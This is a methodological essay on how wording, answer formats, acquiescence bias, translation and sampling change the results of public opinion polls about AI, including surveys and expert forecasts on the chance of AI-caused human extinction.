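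The evidence that the object of the question matters is weaker. "Products and services" suggests things that people choose to use, whereas the "increased use" of AI also covers what employers and governments do with it. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports a 2026 question that also asked about the present, in this case AI's impact on society today. Most Americans called the impact mixed, 35% called it negative and 10% positive. The net score of −25 is far below the +1 for products and services, but the surveys were about a year apart and offered different answer options. Pew's 16-point gap between answers about AI's impact on society and on the respondent personally also suggests that the object matters.

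Second Raven copied both the object and the statement but did not reproduce the Ipsos result. About 30% of its respondents took neither side, compared with 17% in the Ipsos poll, so the two polls may not have offered the same answer options.

### How far acquiescence can move a result

Agree/disagree questions are prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) refers to more than five decades of research on this tendency. According to Pew Research Center, it is more common among less educated and less informed people, and stronger when an interviewer is present.

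Suppose that opinion on a statement is evenly divided, with 45% for it, 45% against and 10% on neither side. Suppose also that one person in ten agrees with everything, and that these people come from all three groups in proportion. Then 4.5 of the 45 points against and 1 of the 10 points in the middle move to "agree". The pollster records 50.5% agreeing and 40.5% disagreeing, a lead of 10 points that the format created. If a share *a* of people agree with anything and a share *p* really hold the view, the formula is:

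recorded agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

The pollster can detect this by giving a random half of the sample the reversed statement. Opinion is still evenly divided, so 50.5% agree with the reversed statement too, and 40.5% disagree with it. The favourable view of AI therefore gets 50.5% in one version and 40.5% in the other, a difference of 10 points, which equals *a*. Averaging the two versions gives 45.5% on each side, which restores the tie. With 500 people per version, the 10-point difference would exceed the margin of error of about 6 points for a simple random sample.

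This method works only if the two statements are true opposites. A person who thinks that AI's benefits and drawbacks are equal should disagree with both "more benefits than drawbacks" and "more drawbacks than benefits". Suppose that 35% see more benefits, 35% see more drawbacks, 20% think they are equal and 10% have no view. With the same one in ten agreeing with everything, 41.5% would agree with the first statement and 49.5% would disagree with the second. The comparison would not reveal the acquiescence, because the people who think they are equal would more than cancel its effect. A third version offering "more benefits", "more drawbacks" and "about equal" would avoid the problem. For the same reason, the 41% who disagreed with Ipsos's statement did not necessarily all see more drawbacks than benefits, although news stories often assume they did.

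Experiments with opposed statements on topics other than AI have found large effects. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* describes work by Hill and Roberts (2023), who randomly gave people opposite versions of yes/no questions about political rumours and facts. They found that acquiescence could inflate the estimated share of people who hold some conspiracy beliefs by 50% or more. In Britain, YouGov compared a neutral question about quitting the European Convention on Human Rights with versions that leaned towards leaving or staying. The results differed from the neutral version by 18 and 13 points. But these versions also used leading language, so the comparison doesn't show how much of either shift came from acquiescence.

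Careless respondents can look like people who acquiesce, because on a low-quality panel some of those who choose "agree" may not have read the statement. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports a replication in which an apparent pattern disappeared when the researchers used a larger and better panel. They traced the pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents whom attention checks had not fully screened out.

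If 10% of Ipsos's American respondents agreed with everything, acquiescence could explain about 11 points of the 41-point gap between Ipsos and Pew. Real agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks would be (42 − 10) / 0.9, or 36%, and real disagreement would be 41 / 0.9, or 46%, so the net score would fall from +1 to −10. The same correction would move the net score for feelings only from −26 to −29, because acquiescence raises both "excited" and "nervous". Asking about feelings would then account for another 19 points of the gap, and the remaining 11 would come from everything else, including the object each question asked about, Pew's forced choice and the samples. Ipsos surveyed adults under 75 online, whereas Pew's panel has no upper age limit and includes people who answer by telephone.

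These numbers depend a lot on the assumed rate. If it were 20%, acquiescence would account for 25 points and the switch to feelings for only 9. The rate can't have been above 31%, because 31% of Americans agreed with Ipsos's statement that they trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, and anyone who agrees with everything must be among them. Ipsos could have measured the rate by reversing the statement for half of its sample.

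### "Agree" against "support"

Pollsters sometimes replace "agree" with "support", hoping for a more meaningful answer. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities tested both wordings on a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, Jamie Elsey and David Moss (2023) estimated national results from the answers of 2,407 adults on the opt-in platform Prolific.

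| Format | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 59% | 12% | 26% | +33 |
| Support or oppose | 58% | 18% | 22% | +36 |

The share of positive answers was practically the same with "support or oppose" as with "agree or disagree". "Support or oppose" had more neutral answers and fewer negative ones, perhaps because opposing a safety measure sounds harsher than disagreeing with a statement about it.

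Every respondent answered in both formats, so this was not a split-ballot experiment. Elsey and Moss varied which format came first, so order should not favour either one. But a person who has just agreed with a statement will probably not oppose it a moment later, and this wish to be consistent could hide a difference between the formats. Comparing only each person's first answer would solve the problem. It would leave about 1,200 people for each format, enough to detect a difference of roughly 4 points or more, ignoring any precision lost to weighting.

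The test also cannot show whether acquiescence inflated the results, because both formats asked people to approve the same statement, and someone who approves of everything would approve it in both. To check, Rethink would have needed a reversed statement, such as one that AI deserves less priority than pandemics and nuclear war.

People can also approve of a priority without feeling very worried, just as they can support fire brigades without often thinking about fires. In the same survey, Elsey and Moss estimated that 68% of adults worried at most "only a little bit" about AI in their daily lives.

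### Forced pairs, separate ratings and lists

Pew's question compares two emotions but doesn't measure how strong either one is. A person who is thrilled and terrified belongs in the same middle group as a person who is slightly excited and slightly concerned. Only 10% of Americans in Pew's 2025 survey were more excited than concerned, yet 38% told Ipsos that AI products made them excited. These results can both be true, because many excited people may be in Pew's middle group, and some may be more concerned than excited.

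Separate questions can reveal such mixed feelings. The 38% of Americans who were excited and the 64% who were nervous add up to 102%. At least 2% therefore agreed with both of Ipsos's statements, and as many as 38% may have. Ipsos could narrow that range by reporting how many people gave each combination of answers.

Separate questions can also show positive and negative views rising together. *Public Opinion*, a chapter from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the global share seeing more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. The share made nervous by AI products also rose, to 52%. (Ipsos's own averages for 2025 differ slightly, at 56% and 53%.) In Pew's format, "more excited" and "more concerned" could both rise only if the middle group shrank. A reader would take that as polarisation, not as people having stronger feelings of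 both kinds.

When Pew asked its 2025 respondents to rate AI's risks and benefits to society separately, 57% rated the risks as high and 25% rated the benefits as high. That 32-point gap is not far from the 40-point gap on the question about excitement and concern, so making people compare their emotions is not the main reason Pew's results are so negative.

YouGov gave people a list of ten feelings and asked them to select all that applied. The percentages add up to 297%, so the average respondent ticked about three. "Cautious" came first with 54%, followed by "concerned" with 47%, "skeptical" with 44% and "curious" with 35%. Only 19% ticked "excited", half the share that agreed with the corresponding Ipsos statement in the same spring.

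People may read a list less carefully than separate questions. Good Authority explains that a list makes respondents evaluate everything at once, and those with little motivation settle for an acceptable answer instead of the most accurate one. Pew Research Center (2019) compared the two formats in a survey of 4,581 US adults. Half got a list of misfortunes, such as losing a home to foreclosure, and ticked the ones their family had experienced. The other half answered yes or no to each. Pew concluded that the yes/no questions tended to be more accurate, especially on sensitive subjects, and it now generally avoids lists.

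That experiment was about events, which either happened or didn't, so the advice applies less well to feelings. A yes/no question about each feeling encourages acquiescence, so the list may make excitement look too rare while Ipsos's statement may make it look too common. The two polls also asked about different things, since YouGov's question was about "advances" in AI. A scale for each feeling, from "not at all excited" to "very excited", would keep people from skimming a list and avoid the temptation to agree.

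### Ranking countries

Ipsos uses the same statements about AI around the world, and journalists often turn the results into rankings. In its 32-country survey of 2026, Ipsos again found the United States, Canada, Australia and Great Britain more nervous and less excited than other countries. Ranking countries by the share who agree is a fair comparison of opinion only if people everywhere are equally ready to agree with statements. Otherwise, the ranking partly reflects differences in that readiness.

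Ipsos's published figures from its 2025 survey of 30 countries allow a rough check. Acquiescence raises the percentages for both "excited" and "nervous", so subtracting one from the other removes most of its effect. By the formula above, the measured difference is (1 − *a*) times the real one, so acquiescence shrinks the difference but never reverses it.

| Country | Excited | Nervous | Sum | Excited minus nervous | Rank on "excited" | Rank on the difference |
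|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 80% | 43% | 123 | +37 | 1 | 1 |
| Thailand | 79% | 58% | 137 | +21 | 2 | 4 |
| India | 65% | 65% | 130 | 0 | 8 (tied) | 15 |
| Japan | 46% | 29% | 75 | +17 | 16 | 6 |
| United States | 38% | 64% | 102 | −26 | 26 | 28 |
| Canada | 31% | 64% | 95 | −33 | 30 | 30 |

India falls from a tie for 8th to 15th, and Japan rises from 16th to 6th. The large sums for Thailand and India are consistent with either acquiescence or real ambivalence. The Japanese were the least likely of all 30 nationalities to agree that AI makes them nervous, that they understand what AI is, and that companies should have to disclose its use. These statements have little in common except their format, so a reluctance to agree seems a better explanation than three separate opinions.

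Acquiescence doesn't explain all of these results. Indonesians agreed with most statements but were among the least likely to be nervous, so their enthusiasm is probably real. Americans also remain pessimistic after the correction, and on a different kind of question in the 2026 survey, they were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse.

Translation adds another difficulty. The Spanish edition of the 2025 report, Ipsos (2025), links to a headline from Chile in which AI "emociona" 46% of people. The verb can mean either "excites" or "moves emotionally". Similarly, the closest Italian word to "nervous" is *nervoso*, which can also mean "irritable". If translators choose a word like that, a country's rank can change without any difference in opinion.

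A second survey suggests that word choice matters here. In 2025 Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. According to Futurism, concern was most common in the United States, Italy, Australia and Brazil. But in Ipsos's survey that year, 44% of respondents in Italy said they were nervous, which ranked 26th of 30 countries, and Brazil was only slightly higher at 46%. In Italian and Portuguese, the words for "concerned" and "nervous" may mean different things. The samples also differed, since Ipsos surveyed only people who are online and Pew used nationally representative samples.

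The format also has a large effect on the overall level of enthusiasm. At most 30% of people in any of Pew's 25 countries were more excited than concerned, while an average of 52% across Ipsos's 30 countries said AI products made them excited. A headline about "global excitement" should therefore quote the question. The best way to correct a ranking of countries would be for Ipsos to reverse each statement for half of the sample in every country, which would let it estimate acquiescence separately for each country.

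### Are Americans negative "no matter how you ask"?

Roser concluded from five probability polls that more Americans are negative than positive about AI, however pollsters word the question. The five questions cover how people feel about AI, what they expect from it and how they judge it, but none uses an agree/disagree statement or is limited to AI products. Several other polls have found a tie or more positive than negative answers.

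| Poll | Positive | Negative | Sample | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos, spring 2025 | 42% | 41% | Online adults under 75 | Agree or disagree that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks |
| YouGov, March 2025 | 26% | 28% | Opt-in panel | Effects on one's own life |
| Second Raven, October 2025 | 50% | 20% | 500 adults matched to the census | Same statement as Ipsos |
| Napolitan, December 2025 | 41% | 40% | Registered voters | Whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America |
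| ABC News and partners, October 2026 | 50% | 49% | Probability sample | Whether AI is good or bad for the respondent personally |

Just Capital's result, 66% positive, is even further from Roser's five, and Rethink Priorities also found a positive lead in 2023.

Roser excluded opt-in polls, which can attract people who like technology. That is a good reason to give YouGov's and Rethink's results less weight, but the wording still matters. In YouGov's opt-in sample, 40% were negative about AI's effects on society and 29% were positive, so a liking for technology did not hide the negative lead on this question.

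The polls also conflict partly because they were taken at different times. Ipsos finished its fieldwork in early April 2025. That month, Quinnipiac measured a net score of −6 for AI's effect on people's daily lives, only 7 points below the Ipsos result. By March 2026 Quinnipiac's score had fallen to −21, so the Ipsos poll, which was close to the others in 2025, looks like an outlier beside five polls from 2026.

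The ABC News result is the hardest to reconcile with Roser's title, because it comes from one of his own five polls. Respondents mostly called AI bad for society but were evenly divided on whether it was bad for them. The same people answered both questions in the same poll, so neither the sample nor the date can explain the difference. Narrower questions put to probability samples can even produce large leads for positive answers, as Annenberg found for medical research and Pew found for chatbots and productivity.

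Other evidence supports a more limited version of the claim. Pew's separate ratings of risks and benefits and Ipsos's 2026 question on society today were not among Roser's five, and both found clear leads for the negative view. In polls with good samples, Americans are more negative than positive about AI as a whole and its effect on society, and more of them report negative feelings about AI than positive ones. They are much closer to evenly divided about its effect on themselves, and many like particular uses of it.

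## Asking whether AI could end humanity

Quinnipiac University found in September 2026 that 73% of US adults were concerned about AI threatening human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports an early-summer poll for The Argument, an American magazine, in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In a 2022 survey of college graduates, the median respondent put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 2%. When the researchers asked the same people again in a different format, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Because the same people gave both answers in the same study, the change in opinion on AI since 2022 can't explain that drop.

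### What "concerned" can mean

Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% of respondents who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. The pollster's release describes the worry as "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". That is easy to be concerned about, because "future" includes systems that nobody has built yet, "could potentially" refers only to a possibility, and a threat to human survival may not end in extinction.

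The danger could also come from how people use AI. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but a model could harm people without coming close to ending humanity.

The word "concerned" also mixes how likely extinction seems with how bad it would be. Rethink Priorities pointed out in 2023 that some respondents to a similar YouGov question may just be reporting how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks extinction fairly likely may be unconcerned because she expects it in 500 years, or because she thinks nothing can be done.

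YouGov's April 2023 poll of 1,000 US citizens shows that people's concern about a possible cause of human extinction can differ from how likely they think it is. The poll asked about nine causes, and the published results include both measures for six of them.

| Cause of extinction | At least somewhat likely | At least somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
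| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

At least 20% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity but were not concerned about it, perhaps because they would accept or even welcome it. For AI, the share who thought this at least somewhat likely and the share who were concerned are nearly the same, but these totals don't show whether the same people gave both answers.

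If "a risk" means any chance above zero, Quinnipiac's result mostly supports the claim that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk, because few people are concerned about something they consider impossible. The true share is probably higher, though. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race, only 10% said it was impossible, and the other 44% were neither concerned nor willing to rule it out. If "a risk" means that extinction is likely, Quinnipiac's result doesn't support the claim, because a person can be concerned about a remote possibility.

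Headlines often go further. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) replaced "concerned" with "fear", although nearly half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) was about a Politico poll on whether AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) was more restrained, reporting that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. But "moderate risk" has the same ambiguity as "concerned". Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of everyone dying could call it a moderate risk, a grave one or an unlikely one.

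Some of the difference between the 46% in 2023 and the 73% in 2026 reflects a real change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%. But both groups are still well below Quinnipiac's 73%. Moderates would have to be far more concerned than liberals for the two pollsters to agree, so some of the difference probably comes from how they ask. One plausible reason is that YouGov originally asked about AI *causing the end* of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to it. Quinnipiac also used live interviewers and a probability sample, while YouGov used an opt-in panel.

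### How often people worry

Rethink Priorities tried to separate anxiety from other meanings of "concern". In April 2023 it asked US adults how much they worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on their lives and society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all, and that fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. That month, YouGov found 46% concerned about AI ending the human race.

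Rethink's question covered every harm from AI, including job losses and fake news, so daily worry about extinction alone was presumably even rarer. In a second survey in June, Elsey and Moss estimated that the share not worrying at all had fallen from 27% to 24% and the share worrying "a fair amount" had risen from 21% to 24%. These changes may just be noise.

These numbers are also hard to judge without a comparison, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges. Most people probably don't worry much about nuclear war on a typical day either. If 72% worry little about AI and 75% worry little about nuclear war, AI is a fairly prominent worry. A question about daily worry should therefore cover several subjects in the same format.

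Rethink Priorities also found that worry about AI was more strongly associated with expecting net harm from it than with expecting extinction. The organization suggests that people can picture losing a job more easily than the end of humanity, and may feel they can do something about job loss. The analysis shows only an association, and worry may itself lead people to expect more harm.

### "Likely", with and without a date

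In 2023, YouGov asked how likely it was that AI would end the human race, without setting a time limit. Of those who responded, 17% thought it very likely and 27% somewhat likely, which gives the 44% in the table. Later that month, Rethink Priorities asked about fixed periods. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

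The same people answered both of Rethink's questions, so the 13-point difference comes from the length of the period. The difference between 22% and 44% is harder to explain. YouGov's question gave no date, so some respondents may have been thinking of the distant future. The answer scales also differed. Someone who thinks the chance is small but real could choose "only slightly likely" in Rethink's poll, but might have chosen "somewhat likely" in YouGov's.

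Differences between the samples probably explain less. People in Rethink's Prolific sample may use AI more than the average adult. In YouGov's poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. If the same pattern held on Prolific, the sample would have raised Rethink's estimates.

YouGov also asked about extinction from any cause, and the time limit mattered even more. 18% thought extinction at least somewhat likely within the next decade, and 51% within the next thousand years. The time limit can also change how much groups seem to disagree. 30% of adults under 30 thought extinction at least somewhat likely within a decade, compared with 13% of those aged 65 and over, but the gap narrowed over longer periods.

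A question that covers a long period can hide disagreement, even among people who know the subject well. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a project that brought together 22 people with opposed views on AI. The worried group put the risk of disaster by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, the groups gave 40% and 30%. A poll with no date would have made them look much alike.

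The Argument's 27% from June 2026 is well below YouGov's 44% from 2023, even though concern has since risen among liberals and held steady among conservatives. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters, not all citizens, and Jain does not mention a time limit or describe the answer scale. The two results therefore do not show that fewer Americans now expect extinction.

People may also misreport their views on this subject, understating the risk of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged or overstating it to avoid seeming naive. Rethink Priorities tried to check for this by asking respondents what share of the population would call extinction from AI within 10 years at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, both higher than the 9% who called it that likely themselves.

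That might mean that people were understating their own belief, but it might also reflect a common error in estimating proportions. In *Some notes on probability judgement*, Navarro (2025), who spent 20 years as a mathematical psychologist, explains that people predictably overestimate small proportions, such as the share of Americans who are transgender, and underestimate large ones, such as the share who own a car. A group that makes up 9% of the population is small enough for people to overestimate. Rethink says that its data can't separate the two explanations.

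### Asking for a percentage

Asking for a number avoids the vagueness of answers like "somewhat likely". In June 2023, Elsey and Moss asked people for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They estimated that US adults would give a median answer of 15% and a mean of 26%, that the most common answer would be about 1%, and that 13% of adults would say there was no chance.

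These summaries differ because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose ten people answer 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 33, 50, 60 and 80%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15%, and the mean is 26%. A journalist could report any of these as what Americans think. The mean is the most misleading, because the four people who answered above it account for 223 of the 260 total points. Elsey and Moss recommend publishing the whole distribution.

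Percentages also don't match people's verbal answers well. Elsey and Moss note that in Rethink's April survey, an estimated 66% called extinction from AI "not at all likely". In June, only 13% gave a chance of zero. The June question covered a longer period, which explains some of the difference, but many people evidently use "not at all likely" for a chance above zero.

In Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalls a New York Times podcast on which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and would err on the side of a lower risk, then suggested 15%. If a pollster had offered her only words, she might well have chosen "unlikely", and so might someone who put the risk at one in a million.

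The percentages may overstate what people believe. The tendency Navarro describes would push up any answer near zero. Some people who answer 50% may mean they have no idea. Elsey and Moss warn that respondents may not fully grasp what their numbers imply, and that answers could depend heavily on how the question is asked and which options it offers.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute showed how large that dependence can be. Between June and October 2022, it ran a tournament on threats to humanity. According to a post the institute wrote with Bridget Williams, the participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute also put some of the questions to a sample of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States.

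The graduates' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the specialists. The researchers then went back to the graduates and showed them about ten events with known probabilities, from a coin landing on tails (1 in 2) to dying from a lightning strike (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the graduates answered by filling in the X in "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage.

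| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The first method gave a probability of 1 in 50 that AI would cause extinction, and the second gave 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times smaller. No other wording effect in AI polling comes close. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would have reason to fund a huge programme if it used the first figure, and almost nothing if it used the second.

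The ratio of the median for AI to the median for all causes hardly changed, at 40% with the first method and 50% with the second. The graduates seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how the danger from AI compares with the total danger, but very little idea what number to give either.

The researchers changed both the answer format and the examples at once, so the result can't show which mattered more. Asking the same people twice may also have affected their answers. A respondent who says 2%, then sees a list of very rare events and gets the same question again, could easily take it as a hint that the first answer was too high.

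The likely explanation is anchoring, the tendency for a number people have just seen to pull their answer towards it. In a further survey, the institute removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that respondents may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may only want to convey that the risk is very low. In the second case, the number they write down depends on the list and is a poor measure of what they believe.

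Asking for a percentage can also anchor people. Most percentages they see in daily life, such as election forecasts and chances of rain, are between 1 and 99. One in 30 million is about 0.0000033%, which hardly anyone would think of typing. A respondent who believes that extinction is possible but extremely unlikely will probably write 1% or 2% when asked for a percentage, but a number in the millions when asked to complete "1 in ___".

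*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), a review of research on presenting numbers, reports that people generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone describing a tiny risk as "1 in X" may therefore need a larger X to make it feel small enough. This would push answers in the direction the institute observed, though the effect seems far too weak to explain a factor of 600,000. The review suggests using frequencies for probabilities below 1%, where percentages need decimals. It also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X, but the institute's examples required people to make that comparison.

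Examples can also make answers more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American would die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. When he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The true figure is around 1 in 50,000, so hearing about a rare event raised her estimate and brought it closer to the truth. One guess proves little, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he didn't know whether examples help on average. Researchers can check guesses about bee stings, but nobody can check whether 2% or 1 in 30 million is closer to the chance of extinction.

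### Are experts exposed to the same effect?

If the format can change graduates' answers this much, the experts' 3% may also depend on it. A member of the institute's staff, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that presented the tournament, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts had already formed views on these questions and superforecasters are more used to reasoning with probabilities.

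There is some support for this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. People who hold to a number through months of argument probably didn't make it up on the spot. But the participants gave percentages throughout, so their stable answers don't show that they would have given equivalent odds. Even if the second method lowered the experts' median by a factor of only 1,000, their 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

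When Rodriguez and Harris published their interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet tried the second method on experts or superforecasters. Another researcher, Pavel Atanasov, was leading a large experiment on how best to ask about low probabilities, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods produced more accurate forecasts than others. The institute had also named this question a research priority in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, where XPT refers to the tournament.

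No published experiment seems to have separated the effect of the format from that of the examples. To do this, researchers could randomly divide new respondents into four groups, one for each combination of percentage or "1 in X" with examples or no examples. A fifth group could see only common events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five, to test whether the rarity of the examples matters. Each person would answer only once, which would remove the possible hint. A few hundred people per group would be enough to detect an effect close to the original size.

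Experts' estimates also depend on how the disaster is defined. Rodriguez and Harris report that experts in the tournament put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, experts gave 20% and superforecasters 9%. When a poll question refers to AI "threatening" or "destroying" humanity, respondents have to decide which of these outcomes it means.

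### Naming AI and letting people name it

A pollster can also ask what might end humanity and count how many people mention AI. In summer 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of British adults would mention AI or robots. A 2023 YouGov poll let Britons choose up to three causes from a list, and about 17% chose AI.

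| Country | Format | Share naming AI |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Up to three causes from a list | 17% |
| Britain, 2024 | Three causes in own words | 9% |
| United States, August 2025 | Up to three causes from a list | 16% |
| United States, 2024 or earlier | Three causes in own words | 7% |
| Netherlands, 2024 or earlier | Three causes in own words | 11% |
| United States, April 2023 | Single most likely cause from a list | 4% |

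The British gap is larger than it looks, because nearly everyone who answered in their own words gave three causes, while people who chose from the list picked about two on average. AI made up around 3% of all answers in the first case and between 8% and 9% in the second. But fewer people chose climate change from the list (38%) than named it in their own words (58%).

Rethink Priorities offers two explanations for the gap. People may not think of AI until they see it on a list, where it seems plausible. Or they may think of it but feel silly writing it down, and seeing it listed makes it feel acceptable. The polls also had different samples and were about a year apart, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

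Another weakness of lists is that AI's ranking depends on the other options. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in April 2023 for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI. Someone who thinks AI has a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war has a 30% chance would have to choose nuclear war. In the same survey, 22% thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years, so a low rank doesn't mean people dismiss the risk. YouGov's US list from August 2025 named eleven causes, including bees dying out and a zombie apocalypse, and AI came fifth, as it did in the British poll.

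Naming a cause may also raise concern. In its April 2023 survey, before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about the nine causes one by one, and concern was higher for nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%), climate change (52%) and AI (46%).

Of all respondents, 83% were at least somewhat concerned about one or more of the nine ways humanity could end, so at least 40% were concerned about a named cause but not about extinction in general.

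YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a general one that includes it. Humanity ending from any cause must be at least as likely as humanity ending because of nuclear weapons. The label doesn't fit perfectly, because concern is not a probability. Someone may be alarmed by nuclear weapons because they could destroy her city, and report that alarm when asked about extinction. Going through the list may also have made people more concerned. For AI the difference from the general question is only 3 points, which is within sampling error, but the overall pattern suggests that naming a cause creates some of the concern found in any poll about AI and extinction.

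### Belief without priority

Jain reports that only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues, while 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two, about 2% did both. So roughly two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly didn't say that extinction was likely, and presumably ranked it highly for other reasons, such as jobs.

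It is odd to think AI will probably kill everyone yet rank it below grocery prices as a concern. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the danger stays theoretical until people see AI's effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. They also expect opinion to change quickly in a crisis.

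Other explanations fit the numbers equally well. Voters may expect extinction in the distant future, or think that no politician can prevent it. Some may have said "likely" without much thought, since the answer has no consequences for them. The poll shows that AI's salience, meaning how highly people rank it against other issues, was very low even among those who called extinction likely. Jain's title says that these voters "don't care", but the poll doesn't show that, because respondents could pick only two issues. A voter who ranks AI third therefore counts the same as one who never thinks about it.

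### Matching the format to the purpose

Pollsters can measure how many people reject the idea entirely by asking whether AI could cause human extinction and including "impossible" and "not sure" among the answers. To measure how many people expect it, they need to specify a date and a clear outcome, such as the death of all humans by 2100. A scale with several low steps, such as "impossible", "very unlikely" and "slightly likely", separates people who see a small chance from those who see a large one.

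Percentages are useful for comparing risks or groups of people, but not yet for measuring how large the public thinks a risk is. Pollsters who ask for them should ask the same question about nuclear war and pandemics, then publish the median, the share answering zero and the full distribution. Until researchers separate the effect of the examples from the effect of the format, pollsters would be sensible to give a random half of the sample the "1 in X" version.

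Questions about concern are useful for learning how people feel, and for tracking trends as long as the wording stays the same. For this reason, YouGov's finding about liberals is more informative than the gap between YouGov's and Quinnipiac's results. A headline should use the pollster's verb and include the split between "very" and "somewhat" concerned. To learn whether the concern is part of people's lives, pollsters should ask how often people worry about AI ending humanity and about other dangers.

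An open question shows what respondents think of without prompting. It has to come before any mention of AI, ideally in a survey that respondents don't know is about technology. None of these formats can replace a ranking of issues for predicting how people will vote. Asking voters for their top five issues instead of their top two would show whether AI ranks just below the top two or much lower.

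## What respondents read before the question

In early April 2023, YouGov told 20,810 US adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing certain large AI systems because of "profound risks to society and humanity". It then asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported one. The introductory text may have increased support, since it cited many apparent experts who all favoured a pause.

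Text before a question can affect answers by reminding people of something they already know, as the block of questions about inflation did in the Monetary Control Bill experiment, or by telling them something new. If the text names an authority, people with no view of their own may adopt the authority's view, or guess that the pollster wants them to. Earlier questions can have the same effects without stating anything.

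### The pause experiment

YouGov tested the suspicion on 7–11 April with a split-ballot experiment on 1,000 US citizens from its opt-in panel. About a third saw the question alone, and another third saw it with the original text about the letter. The rest saw the same text plus a sentence in which critics said the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with "enormous social and economic benefits". Later that month Rethink Priorities asked its own version, telling respondents only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly giving the opposing view of "other technology leaders".

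| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents read | Support | Oppose | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April | The letter and its warning | 69% | 13% | 18% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No context | 57% | 22% | 21% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter and its warning | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The letter, its warning and its critics | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | "Some" leaders for, others against | 51% | 25% | 24% |

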